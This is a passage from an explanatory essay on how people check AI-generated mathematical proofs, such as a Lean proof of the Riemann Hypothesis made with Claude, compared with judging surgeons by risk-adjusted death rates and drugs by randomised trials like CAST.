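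The written argument is being examined more slowly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) constructs the underlying flow and refers readers especially to the sections and appendices where OpenAI constructs it. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) adds the rapidly varying pulses that cancel the remaining infinite force. If this work holds up, mathematicians will have a second written proof of the theorem, whatever they conclude about OpenAI's.

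On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on a fluid with no outside force. They claim that such a fluid can start out smooth and still reach infinite speed. This would disprove statement A, and it would also prove C again, because zero counts as a smooth force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* therefore calls the result stronger than OpenAI's.

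However, the evidence for it was weaker at the end of November. Two days after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. A later Hindustan Times article, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that Buckmaster and Alpöge had yet to release. Such a certificate is usually a set of calculated values with guaranteed limits on their errors, which others can recheck by computer. Until they release it, readers can study the argument but have to take those calculations on trust. The article also noted that no outsider had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real problem.

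Outsiders have nothing to check for another of OpenAI's claims. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles, exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This may prevent the release of a flawed proof, but it leaves everyone else relying on OpenAI and the committee. The official problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy above empty space, and without a published statement other mathematicians can't tell if OpenAI's model has proved that.

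## The Riemann Hypothesis: certified by machines before anyone could explain it

OpenAI published a written proof along with its Lean proof, so mathematicians had an argument to read even where the two differed. On 20 November 2026, the day Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Buckmaster posted their paper on fluids, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that existed only in Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified it the next day. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

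### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any given number. Up to one trillion, the estimate is about 37,607,950,281 and the true count is 37,607,912,018, a difference of 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such differences to the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. As Hindustan Times explains, the function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part is exactly 1/2.

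If that is true, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that the difference would then be less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 up. When x is one trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that they had checked trillions of zeros by computer and found every one on the line. But some patterns in number theory hold in every case anyone has tried and still fail later. For example, the estimate above is too high for every x at which anyone has checked it, yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x. The first such x is below 10^317 but far too large for any count to reach.

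### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives their total length as 17,374,215 lines. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments.

In the note, Alpöge only outlines the argument, which is derived from a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov found an upper limit on the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can have at most 1,000 zeros. If it has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution, which roughly means that its first nine derivatives are also zero there, each solution counts as ten of those zeros, so there can be at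 most 100 solutions.

Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reprints Alpöge's description of the substitute. He and Claude used a chain of "theta lifts", transformations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using about √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X.

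Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned that his own account of them "might make zero sense". He also wrote that the full written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later he said this had been a joke and apologised. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had gone public the day before his announcement.

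Someone judging the proof by its author's account would have had good reasons to doubt it. Those reasons did not affect the result, because the Lean check does not rely on that account.

### Ruling out a false pass

An archive can compile without proving the theorem in its title. Over the next few days, outsiders worked through the ways this could have happened.

| What could have gone wrong | What outsiders did | Result |
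|---|---|---|
| An unfinished step | Compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for `sorry` | No errors and no `sorry` |
| A hidden assumption | Listed the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| A mistake in the software around the kernel | Replayed every file through the kernel | Accepted |
| A mistake in the kernel | Ran four independently written checkers | Accepted by all four |
| Harmful code in the files | Rebuilt the proof in isolation and checked a plain export | The same export, accepted |
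| A different theorem under the same name | Compared it with Mathlib's statement | Identical, according to two tools |

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks and published the records. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check he ran at the University of Waterloo. He compiled Alpöge's archive, listed its axioms and replayed it through the kernel. He then ran nanoda, one of the independent checkers, on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. Everything finished without errors on 21 November. Rubinstein did this with the help of Claude Code, which is made by the company behind the proof, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers. He published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the run.

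Independent checkers are useful because Lean has had faults. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since patched, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. This is reasonable, but independently written programs tended to fail together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, therefore provide a further safeguard, with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

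The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. Mint (2026) quotes the communities as certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct".

Some of the longest runs had not finished by then. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was waiting for a full run of Comparator, a tool that compares a proof's theorem with a separately written statement and then checks the proof. Maier noted on 22 November that this run had not yet produced a result for the main proof, but that no check had rejected the proof.

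### Is it the right statement?

On 25 November, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet claimed to have confirmed that the formal statement expressed the actual problem. For the Riemann proof, this was already out of date. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the joint statement had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. A tool can establish that the two match, but people have to judge what Mathlib's version means. Rubinstein published all five of Alpöge's theorems with an explanation of why they express the hypothesis and its generalised form. Maier reports that members of the community also read Mathlib's definitions by hand.

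In slightly simplified Lean, the statement is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, zeta s = 0 →
    (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    s ≠ 1 → re s = 1/2
```

It means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The function is infinite at 1, so the statement excludes that point, which makes Lean's default value there irrelevant.

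A claim about every zero becomes too easy to prove if the conditions exclude zeros that should count, but a reader can see from these few lines that they don't. It would also be too easy if `zeta` were the wrong function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how mathematicians built this part of Mathlib and used the same definitions to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem, which implies that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have made those proofs fail. Eric Wieser suggested this kind of safeguard for the Navier–Stokes statement.

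Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adapted the statement to suit the proof, because others had already written it. The American Institute of Mathematics had used it in a Lean list of open problems, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean users had also prepared for a claim like this. In December 2025, one member of the Lean community (2025) wanted Comparator tested thoroughly "so it is ready when it is actually needed".

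Another check avoids the zeta function entirely. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when an inequality about divisors holds for every whole number n above 5,040. The sum of the divisors of n must be less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. For 5,040 itself the divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the limit of about 19,240. For 10,080 they add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal argument to prove Robin's inequality in Lean, and that the result passed a full Comparator run. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read this statement instead, which needs little more than divisors and logarithms.

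### A shorter proof and an incomplete guide

On 24 November Alpöge wrote that his code was "full of garbage". The next day Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. Both prove the same five theorems.

Rubinstein finished checking the compact version on 26 November. Comparator confirmed that the statements matched, and six kernels accepted the proof after five hours. He ran Comparator without its sandbox, which isolates the files during the check, because his computers didn't allow it. Sutherland used the sandbox and got the same result. These runs made the unfinished checks of 22 November less important, since the theorem no longer depends on the original 17 million lines.

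Rubinstein is also writing a guide for people, with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from a main inequality, which limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader who followed every page would therefore know only that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if those thirteen statements are.

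Rubinstein states what he takes from the Lean files and lists what remains to be written. He will also need to make sure each restated hypothesis matches the Lean theorem it replaces.

In early December, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete account that people could read. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that no human yet fully understood the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* claims that some Fields medallists were beginning to understand it, but gives no details.

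The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether the proof qualifies for its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules come from "a pre-AI era".

Without a formal version, a proof can take much longer to be accepted. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a rival proof, a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and Understanding AI reports that they were still working through it. Masullo says the draft has problems and is far from ready, but it may already contain ideas that a reader can follow and use.

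### Earlier proofs that people could not follow

Mathematicians have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken proved that every map contains at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then spent more than 1,000 hours showing that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours, which was more work than anyone could check by hand.

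William Thurston, another Fields medallist, discussed the controversy in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought it reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem itself. He measured mathematicians' success by how much their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it clearly. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes his broader argument that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

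The theorem's later history supports his distinction. Others reduced the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, another proof checker, which removed any serious doubt about the computer's part. But fifty years after Appel and Haken, nobody has found a proof that people can check without a computer, so mathematicians are certain the theorem is true but still lack the explanation that critics wanted in 1976.

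The proof of the Kepler conjecture drew a different complaint, that referees could not check all of it. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by a greengrocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees studied it for several years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then began Flyspeck, a project to remove the remaining doubt by turning the proof into a form that proof checkers could verify. He completed it with a large team in 2014, and it removed that doubt.

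Confidence in the Riemann proof reached a similar level much faster. Within days, Maynard told *The New York Times* that he was 98% or 99% certain of the proof, according to Hindustan Times. But he was disappointed by the lack of an explanation, saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true."

Formalising a proof can also help when too few experts are able to check it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at Bonn, asked Lean's users to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure of the argument. Within half a year, volunteers led by Johan Commelin had confirmed the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in 2022. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

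Scholze wrote afterwards that when he posed the challenge, he had not understood why his own argument worked. The volunteers had to formalise much of the convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents, that the proof needed. This led him to see the main idea, which was that his proof replaced a non-convex problem about real numbers with a convex one about whole numbers. Commelin found a simpler substitute for one of the more difficult objects in the proof.

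Those benefits came from people writing the Lean code themselves and asking what each step required. Claude did most of that work for the Riemann proof, so nobody learned from it in the same way. People may learn some of the same things by exploring a finished formal proof, but only if they choose to.

### What the theorem gives at once

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis or a generalised form of it. Many of them, including Schoenfeld's limit on the count of primes, now hold without that assumption, and their authors don't have to understand Alpöge's proof. Another such result concerns Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number n is prime. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, the test is always right when it tries every value up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 values for a 100-digit number. A program that does this has not changed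 since October, but its answers are now proven correct. Mathematicians had already found a slower test in 2002 that needs no such assumption.

The exact statement Lean certified still matters. Alpöge's generalised theorem covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Many results need the hypothesis for wider families of functions. The decimal for 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7, and mathematicians believe that infinitely many primes have the longest cycle possible for them. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that this follows from a generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but for functions outside Alpöge's theorem. It therefore remains unproved, although a headline announcing a proof of the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" might suggest otherwise. Alpöge expects to extend the method further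 with more time.

To make such an extension themselves, mathematicians need to know how the proof works and which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet's functions. The certificate doesn't show this, or whether a simpler definition would have shortened the proof, as Commelin's substitute did for Scholze. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told *Scientific American* that a proof people understood could complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him calling it "something like a Rosetta Stone".

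Some philosophers would say that even a readable formal proof lacks the knowledge of its subject that an informal proof carries. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes this line of criticism, which goes back to 1999 and holds that formal proofs only arrange symbols. The Liquid Tensor Experiment suggests that people can recover some of that knowledge from a formal proof, although Scholze already knew the subject extremely well.

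### Was it wrong to release it?

Brian Conrad of Stanford told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal told *Nature* the release was "garbled". He argued that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Anthropic had done something closer to this in August, when Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians, including Alpöge, examined Claude's work to understand it, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

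Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release on his blog on 23 November. He borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense. Calegari insisted that understanding remains the goal and concluded, "Now the work on RH can begin".

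Later events support Calegari on this point. Within six days, Sernau's team had cut the proof to 76,000 lines and Rubinstein had written the first drafts of a guide. Outsiders could not have started this work if Alpöge had waited until he understood everything. But the early release left other people to do much of the explaining. Alpöge has promised to write the proof up properly, and the complaint will be stronger if he does not.

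Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields medallist, whose worry is broader, said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the result and compared it to "strip-mining the landscape". In March he had explained that they prize problems like this one partly because a solution seems to require new mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because any new mathematics in this proof is still in the files for anyone who can extract it, but it fits better if people lose their reason to look.

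Thurston had seen this happen. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the field, and some advised students to avoid it because he was solving everything. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained. He blamed the departures partly on his papers, which were hard for newcomers to learn from, and partly on the way mathematicians earn credit by proving theorems first. When he later worked on three-dimensional shapes, he put much more effort into helping others understand his methods.

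Somebody will probably explain the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because the problem is so famous that the explanation alone would make someone's reputation. A certified theorem in a less popular field may have only a handful of possible readers, and they may have little to gain from explaining a result that everyone already accepts.

### More proofs than readers

The number of such theorems is growing quickly. OpenAI released ten proofs in August 2026 and 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October, which it introduced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

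Checking the formal proofs takes little human time. Alpöge's original 17 million lines took con-leche about three and a quarter minutes. Hybrid Horizons' *The Reader Number* points out that anyone who knows enough computing to follow instructions can rerun such a check, whereas understanding ten results from ten different fields would take even people with doctorates weeks per result. At two weeks each, one person would need about 28 years to understand 722 manuscripts.

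AI systems can help to explain proofs, as they do with Rubinstein's guide, and Lean can check any step of an explanation that somebody formalises, but not whether the explanation helps anyone understand the proof. A model could expand each of the 76,000 lines into a correct English sentence, and a mathematician might read them all with no better idea of why the hypothesis is true. People have to judge whether an explanation helps, for example by trying to use the method on a different problem.

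Two of OpenAI's manuscripts concern the zeta function itself. One, dated 30 September, claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and the other gives a weaker limit of 11/12. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) cites Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier techniques contributed to the work. On 22 October, Dunn believed the 11/12 argument was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. A month later, Alpöge's theorem implied both limits, because it puts the real part of every nontrivial zero at 1/2. Mathematicians no longer need either manuscript to establish the limits, so the remaining reason to read them is to learn how their arguments work.

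## Surgeon report cards and clinical trials: judging medical work by what happens to patients

Patients can find out how many of a heart surgeon's earlier patients died. They can't inspect their own operation because they are unconscious during it, and nobody can write a formal statement of a successful operation and have a proof checker confirm that the surgeon met it. New York State has published death rates for heart surgery by hospital since December 1990 and by surgeon since 1992. Most of the research on these "report cards" concerns coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery.

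### Allowing for sicker patients

A surgeon who accepts frail patients will usually lose more of them than an equally good surgeon who doesn't. To compare the two fairly, statisticians use risk adjustment, which estimates how many deaths to expect from the patients' condition before the operation. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes the steps:

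1. Hospitals report about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure.
2. Statisticians use the records of patients across the state to work out which facts predict death, and how strongly.
3. The resulting formula gives each patient a probability of dying in hospital or within 30 days of surgery.
4. Adding up these probabilities gives the hospital's expected deaths.
5. Dividing actual deaths by expected deaths gives a ratio. A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected.
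6. Multiplying the ratio by the state's average death rate, 1.56% in 2015, gives the hospital's adjusted rate.

The table applies this to four of the 38 hospitals that performed bypasses in 2015.

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | Adjusted rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimonides | 255 | 8 | 5.8 | 1.38 | 2.14% | 0.92% to 4.22% |
| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 5.9 | 1.69 | 2.62% | 1.26% to 4.82% |
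| St. Peter's | 344 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.28 | 0.43% | 0.01% to 2.39% |
| University Hospital, Brooklyn | 36 | 6 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 12.60% | 4.60% to 27.43% |

Maimonides lost 3.1% of its patients and Buffalo General 2.1%, but Maimonides had sicker patients, so its adjusted rate was lower than Buffalo General's. The department treats a hospital as an outlier only if its whole confidence interval lies above or below the state average. In 2015 the Brooklyn hospital was the only outlier. If its patients had faced only the risk that the formula predicted, the chance of six or more deaths would have been about 1 in 8,000.

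A patient can read this table without knowing anything about surgery. Step 1 required medical knowledge, because someone had to decide which facts about a patient matter. New York relies on a committee of heart surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists for advice. Hospitals fill in the forms themselves, so the department checks samples of them against patients' medical records.

Patients' opinions of surgeons are much easier to collect but are a poor guide to survival. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* reports online ratings for 590 of 614 heart surgeons in five states, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. The ratings had almost no correlation with adjusted death rates (−0.06). Patients can describe how a surgeon treated them, but they have usually seen the result of only one operation.

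### Deaths fell in New York, and elsewhere too

Edward Hannan, a consultant to the programme, and his colleagues studied all 57,187 bypass patients whom New York hospitals discharged from 1989 to 1992. The death rate fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. The records showed patients becoming sicker, so the rate adjusted for their condition fell further, by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Hannan and his colleagues gave the programme much of the credit.

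But the death rate fell similarly in Massachusetts, which published no such figures. Ghali, Ash and colleagues found in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* that the state's adjusted death rate was 42% lower in 1994 than in 1990. Surgery was improving in many places, so a fall after publication does not show that publication caused it.

Other comparisons favour New York. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, summarises a study of elderly patients in which deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide, though these figures are not adjusted for risk. Hannan, in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, later reported that adjusted death rates stayed about the same in most regions between 1994 and 1999. They fell significantly only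 in New Jersey, the one region that started a programme during those years. But *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* cites a study in which hospital deaths in Cleveland, where results were also published, fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. Publication probably helped in New York, but nobody has established by how much.

If the report cards did help, patients choosing better surgeons were probably not the main reason. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that a good or bad score did not change a hospital's or surgeon's later share of patients. But surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. The Department of Health says that many hospitals also found and corrected faults in their care. Hospitals could tell from the death rate that something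 was wrong, but they needed medical knowledge to find the cause.

### The patients surgeons turned away

A surgeon can also improve his score by refusing risky patients. Suppose 1,000 heart patients look the same on the state's form, so the state estimates that each has a 2.4% chance of dying in surgery. The surgeon can see that 200 of them are frail. These patients have an 8% chance of dying if he operates and a 12% chance if he doesn't. The other 800 have a 1% chance of dying in surgery.

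| | He operates on everyone | He refuses 100 frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Deaths after surgery | 24 | 16 |
| Expected deaths | 24 | 21.6 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Deaths among refused patients | 0 | 12 |
| All deaths | 24 | 28 |

His score improves by about a quarter although four more people die, because the report counts only patients who had the operation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this had happened in New York and in Pennsylvania, which began publishing similar figures in 1992. They compared changes from 1987 to 1994 among elderly patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, in the two states with changes elsewhere. To include patients surgeons might have refused, they followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack. Hospitals have little choice about admitting these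 patients, whereas most bypasses are planned. They judged how sick each patient was by hospital spending on that patient in the previous year.

Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' spending in the year before surgery fell by 7.0% in New York and Pennsylvania and by 1.6% in three neighbouring states, and it hardly changed in all other states combined. Heart-attack patients did not show this difference, so the two states' cardiac patients had not simply become healthier. Among heart-attack patients, bypasses became more common only for those who had not been in hospital the year before.

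The sicker patients did worse. They were less likely to have a blocked artery opened with a balloon, the main alternative to a bypass. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points. The average for all heart-attack patients was about 9%. In one version of the analysis, the sicker patients' death rate also rose significantly, by 0.82 percentage points, but in another it did not.

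When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had a bypass, as earlier studies had done, they found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The same records therefore gave a favourable or an unfavourable result, depending on whether the study included patients who never had the operation.

Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Even a surgeon who trusts the risk adjustment has a reason to be selective, because a few unlucky deaths can put him at the bottom of the list. Hospitals can face serious consequences too. Once Massachusetts had also begun to publish death rates, one heart-surgery programme there had to suspend its work temporarily after repeatedly showing high rates, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*.

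Defenders of the New York programme reply that access to surgery improved. In *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (1998), Peterson, DeLong and colleagues examined the claim that the programme drove patients to other states. California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports that they found the share of New York patients who went elsewhere for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. They also found that elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to have a bypass. But Dranove and colleagues found more bypasses too, and all the extra ones went to healthier patients, so an increase in the total doesn't rule out patient selection.

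Hannan's records, in which New York's bypass patients became sicker, also conflict with Dranove's, in which patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. The studies cover different years and patients, which may explain the conflict. Hospitals may also have begun to record risk factors more thoroughly once these affected their scores, which would raise the number of expected deaths and lower the adjusted death rate without any change in care.

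Dranove and colleagues do not conclude that report cards are always harmful. They measured only the first few years, before surgeons had much time to improve their skills or leave the field. They also found one benefit, that teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill patients. They suggested publishing results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation, so that refusing to operate on a patient would no longer remove her from the figures.

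Since 2006, New York's public reports on surgeons have left out the riskiest patients, those in cardiogenic shock, a condition involving dangerously low blood pressure. Surgery may be the best chance of survival for some of them, and leaving them out gives surgeons one less reason to refuse them. But it also means the public can't use the reports to check how well surgeons treat these patients, who numbered 610 in the three years to November 2015.

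### How many operations a comparison needs

Even with honest records and no selection, small numbers make death rates hard to interpret. Suppose a surgeon's patients should have a 2% death rate, but his true rate is 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a surgeon whose rate is 2%, a health department needs about this many operations:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

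The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false accusations, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much luck affects the result at each death rate. In 390 operations an average surgeon would have about eight deaths, and the department would raise an alarm at 13. The bad surgeon would average 15 or 16, but about one time in five he would have fewer than 13 by luck.

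Dimick and colleagues (2004) asked how many US hospitals perform enough operations for death rates to be a useful measure of quality. They calculated this minimum for seven operations whose death rates others had proposed as quality measures.

| Operation | Share of hospitals that performed enough |
|---|---|
| Coronary bypass | 90% |
| Brain surgery through the skull | 33% |
| Heart surgery on children | 25% |
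| Repair of a swollen abdominal artery | 8% |
| Removal of part of the pancreas | 2% |
| Removal of part of the gullet | 1% |
| Hip replacement | Under 1% |

A hospital had to perform at least 219 bypasses or 2,668 hip replacements to reveal a doubling in the death rate. The formula above gives exactly these numbers for death rates that double from 3.5% and 0.3%, respectively. Hip replacements are so safe that almost no hospital performs enough of them to detect a doubling in deaths.

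Poor results in bypass surgery have also become harder to detect as the operation has become safer. Detecting a death rate twice New York's 2015 average of 1.56% would take about 500 operations, and the state's busiest hospital performed 481 that year. The Brooklyn hospital stood out after 36 operations only because it had eight times the expected deaths. For individual surgeons, the state combines three years of results.

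A record without deaths can be equally misleading. MDedge's *Hospital mortality reports are not always best measure* describes a study, also by Dimick, of hospitals that had reported no deaths from certain operations. For most of the operations, patients' risk at these hospitals was similar to that elsewhere, but for pancreatic cancer surgery it was higher, at 11.2% compared with 8.7%. These hospitals had also performed fewer operations, so many had probably just been lucky.

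### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat and raised deaths

Deaths accumulate slowly, so doctors often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. These proxies are called surrogate outcomes. Choosing a good one takes medical knowledge, and experts can get it wrong.

Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would also prevent deaths. In June 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, to find out. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* says they planned to include 4,400 patients at 27 centres.

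In the trial described in *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave patients a drug and continued only with those whose irregular heartbeats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, by the surrogate measure, for every patient in the comparison.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients either drug. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is one extra death for about every 21 patients who took a drug. Suppressing the irregular beats did not remove the danger they indicated, which is the kind of failure Goodhart's law describes.

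A doctor who prescribed these drugs would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. With 20 such patients, she could expect one or two deaths in ten months instead of about one, and she would see their heartbeats improve. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that patients on the drugs had no more fainting, chest pain or non-fatal heart attacks than those on the placebo, so these would not have warned her either.

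### What random assignment lets a non-expert conclude

If the drugs had made no difference, each of the 89 patients who died would have been about equally likely to be in either group. The chance of getting 63 or more heads in 89 coin tosses is less than one in 10,000, so luck is a very poor explanation for the uneven split in deaths.

The patients on the drugs were also unlikely to have been much sicker to begin with. Risk adjustment corrects only for recorded facts, but random assignment tends to spread every kind of difference evenly between large groups, including frailty that nobody recorded. Someone who knows nothing about the heart can therefore conclude that these drugs killed patients like those in the trial. Two years later, the researchers still described how the drugs caused these deaths as unknown.

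Results are harder to extend to other cases without an explanation. *Preliminary report* cautions that its results might not apply to other kinds of patients. CAST also included a third drug, moricizine, and the deaths from the first two drugs did not show whether it was dangerous. The researchers kept testing it until August 1991, when they stopped early because of excess deaths among patients taking it as well.

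Designing a trial takes much more knowledge than reading its result. The designers have to decide which patients to include and how many, what to compare the treatment with, how long to follow the patients, and when to stop. The most important choice is which outcome to measure. If the CAST researchers had judged the drugs by whether they suppressed abnormal heartbeats, both would have passed.

### Random trials of medical AI

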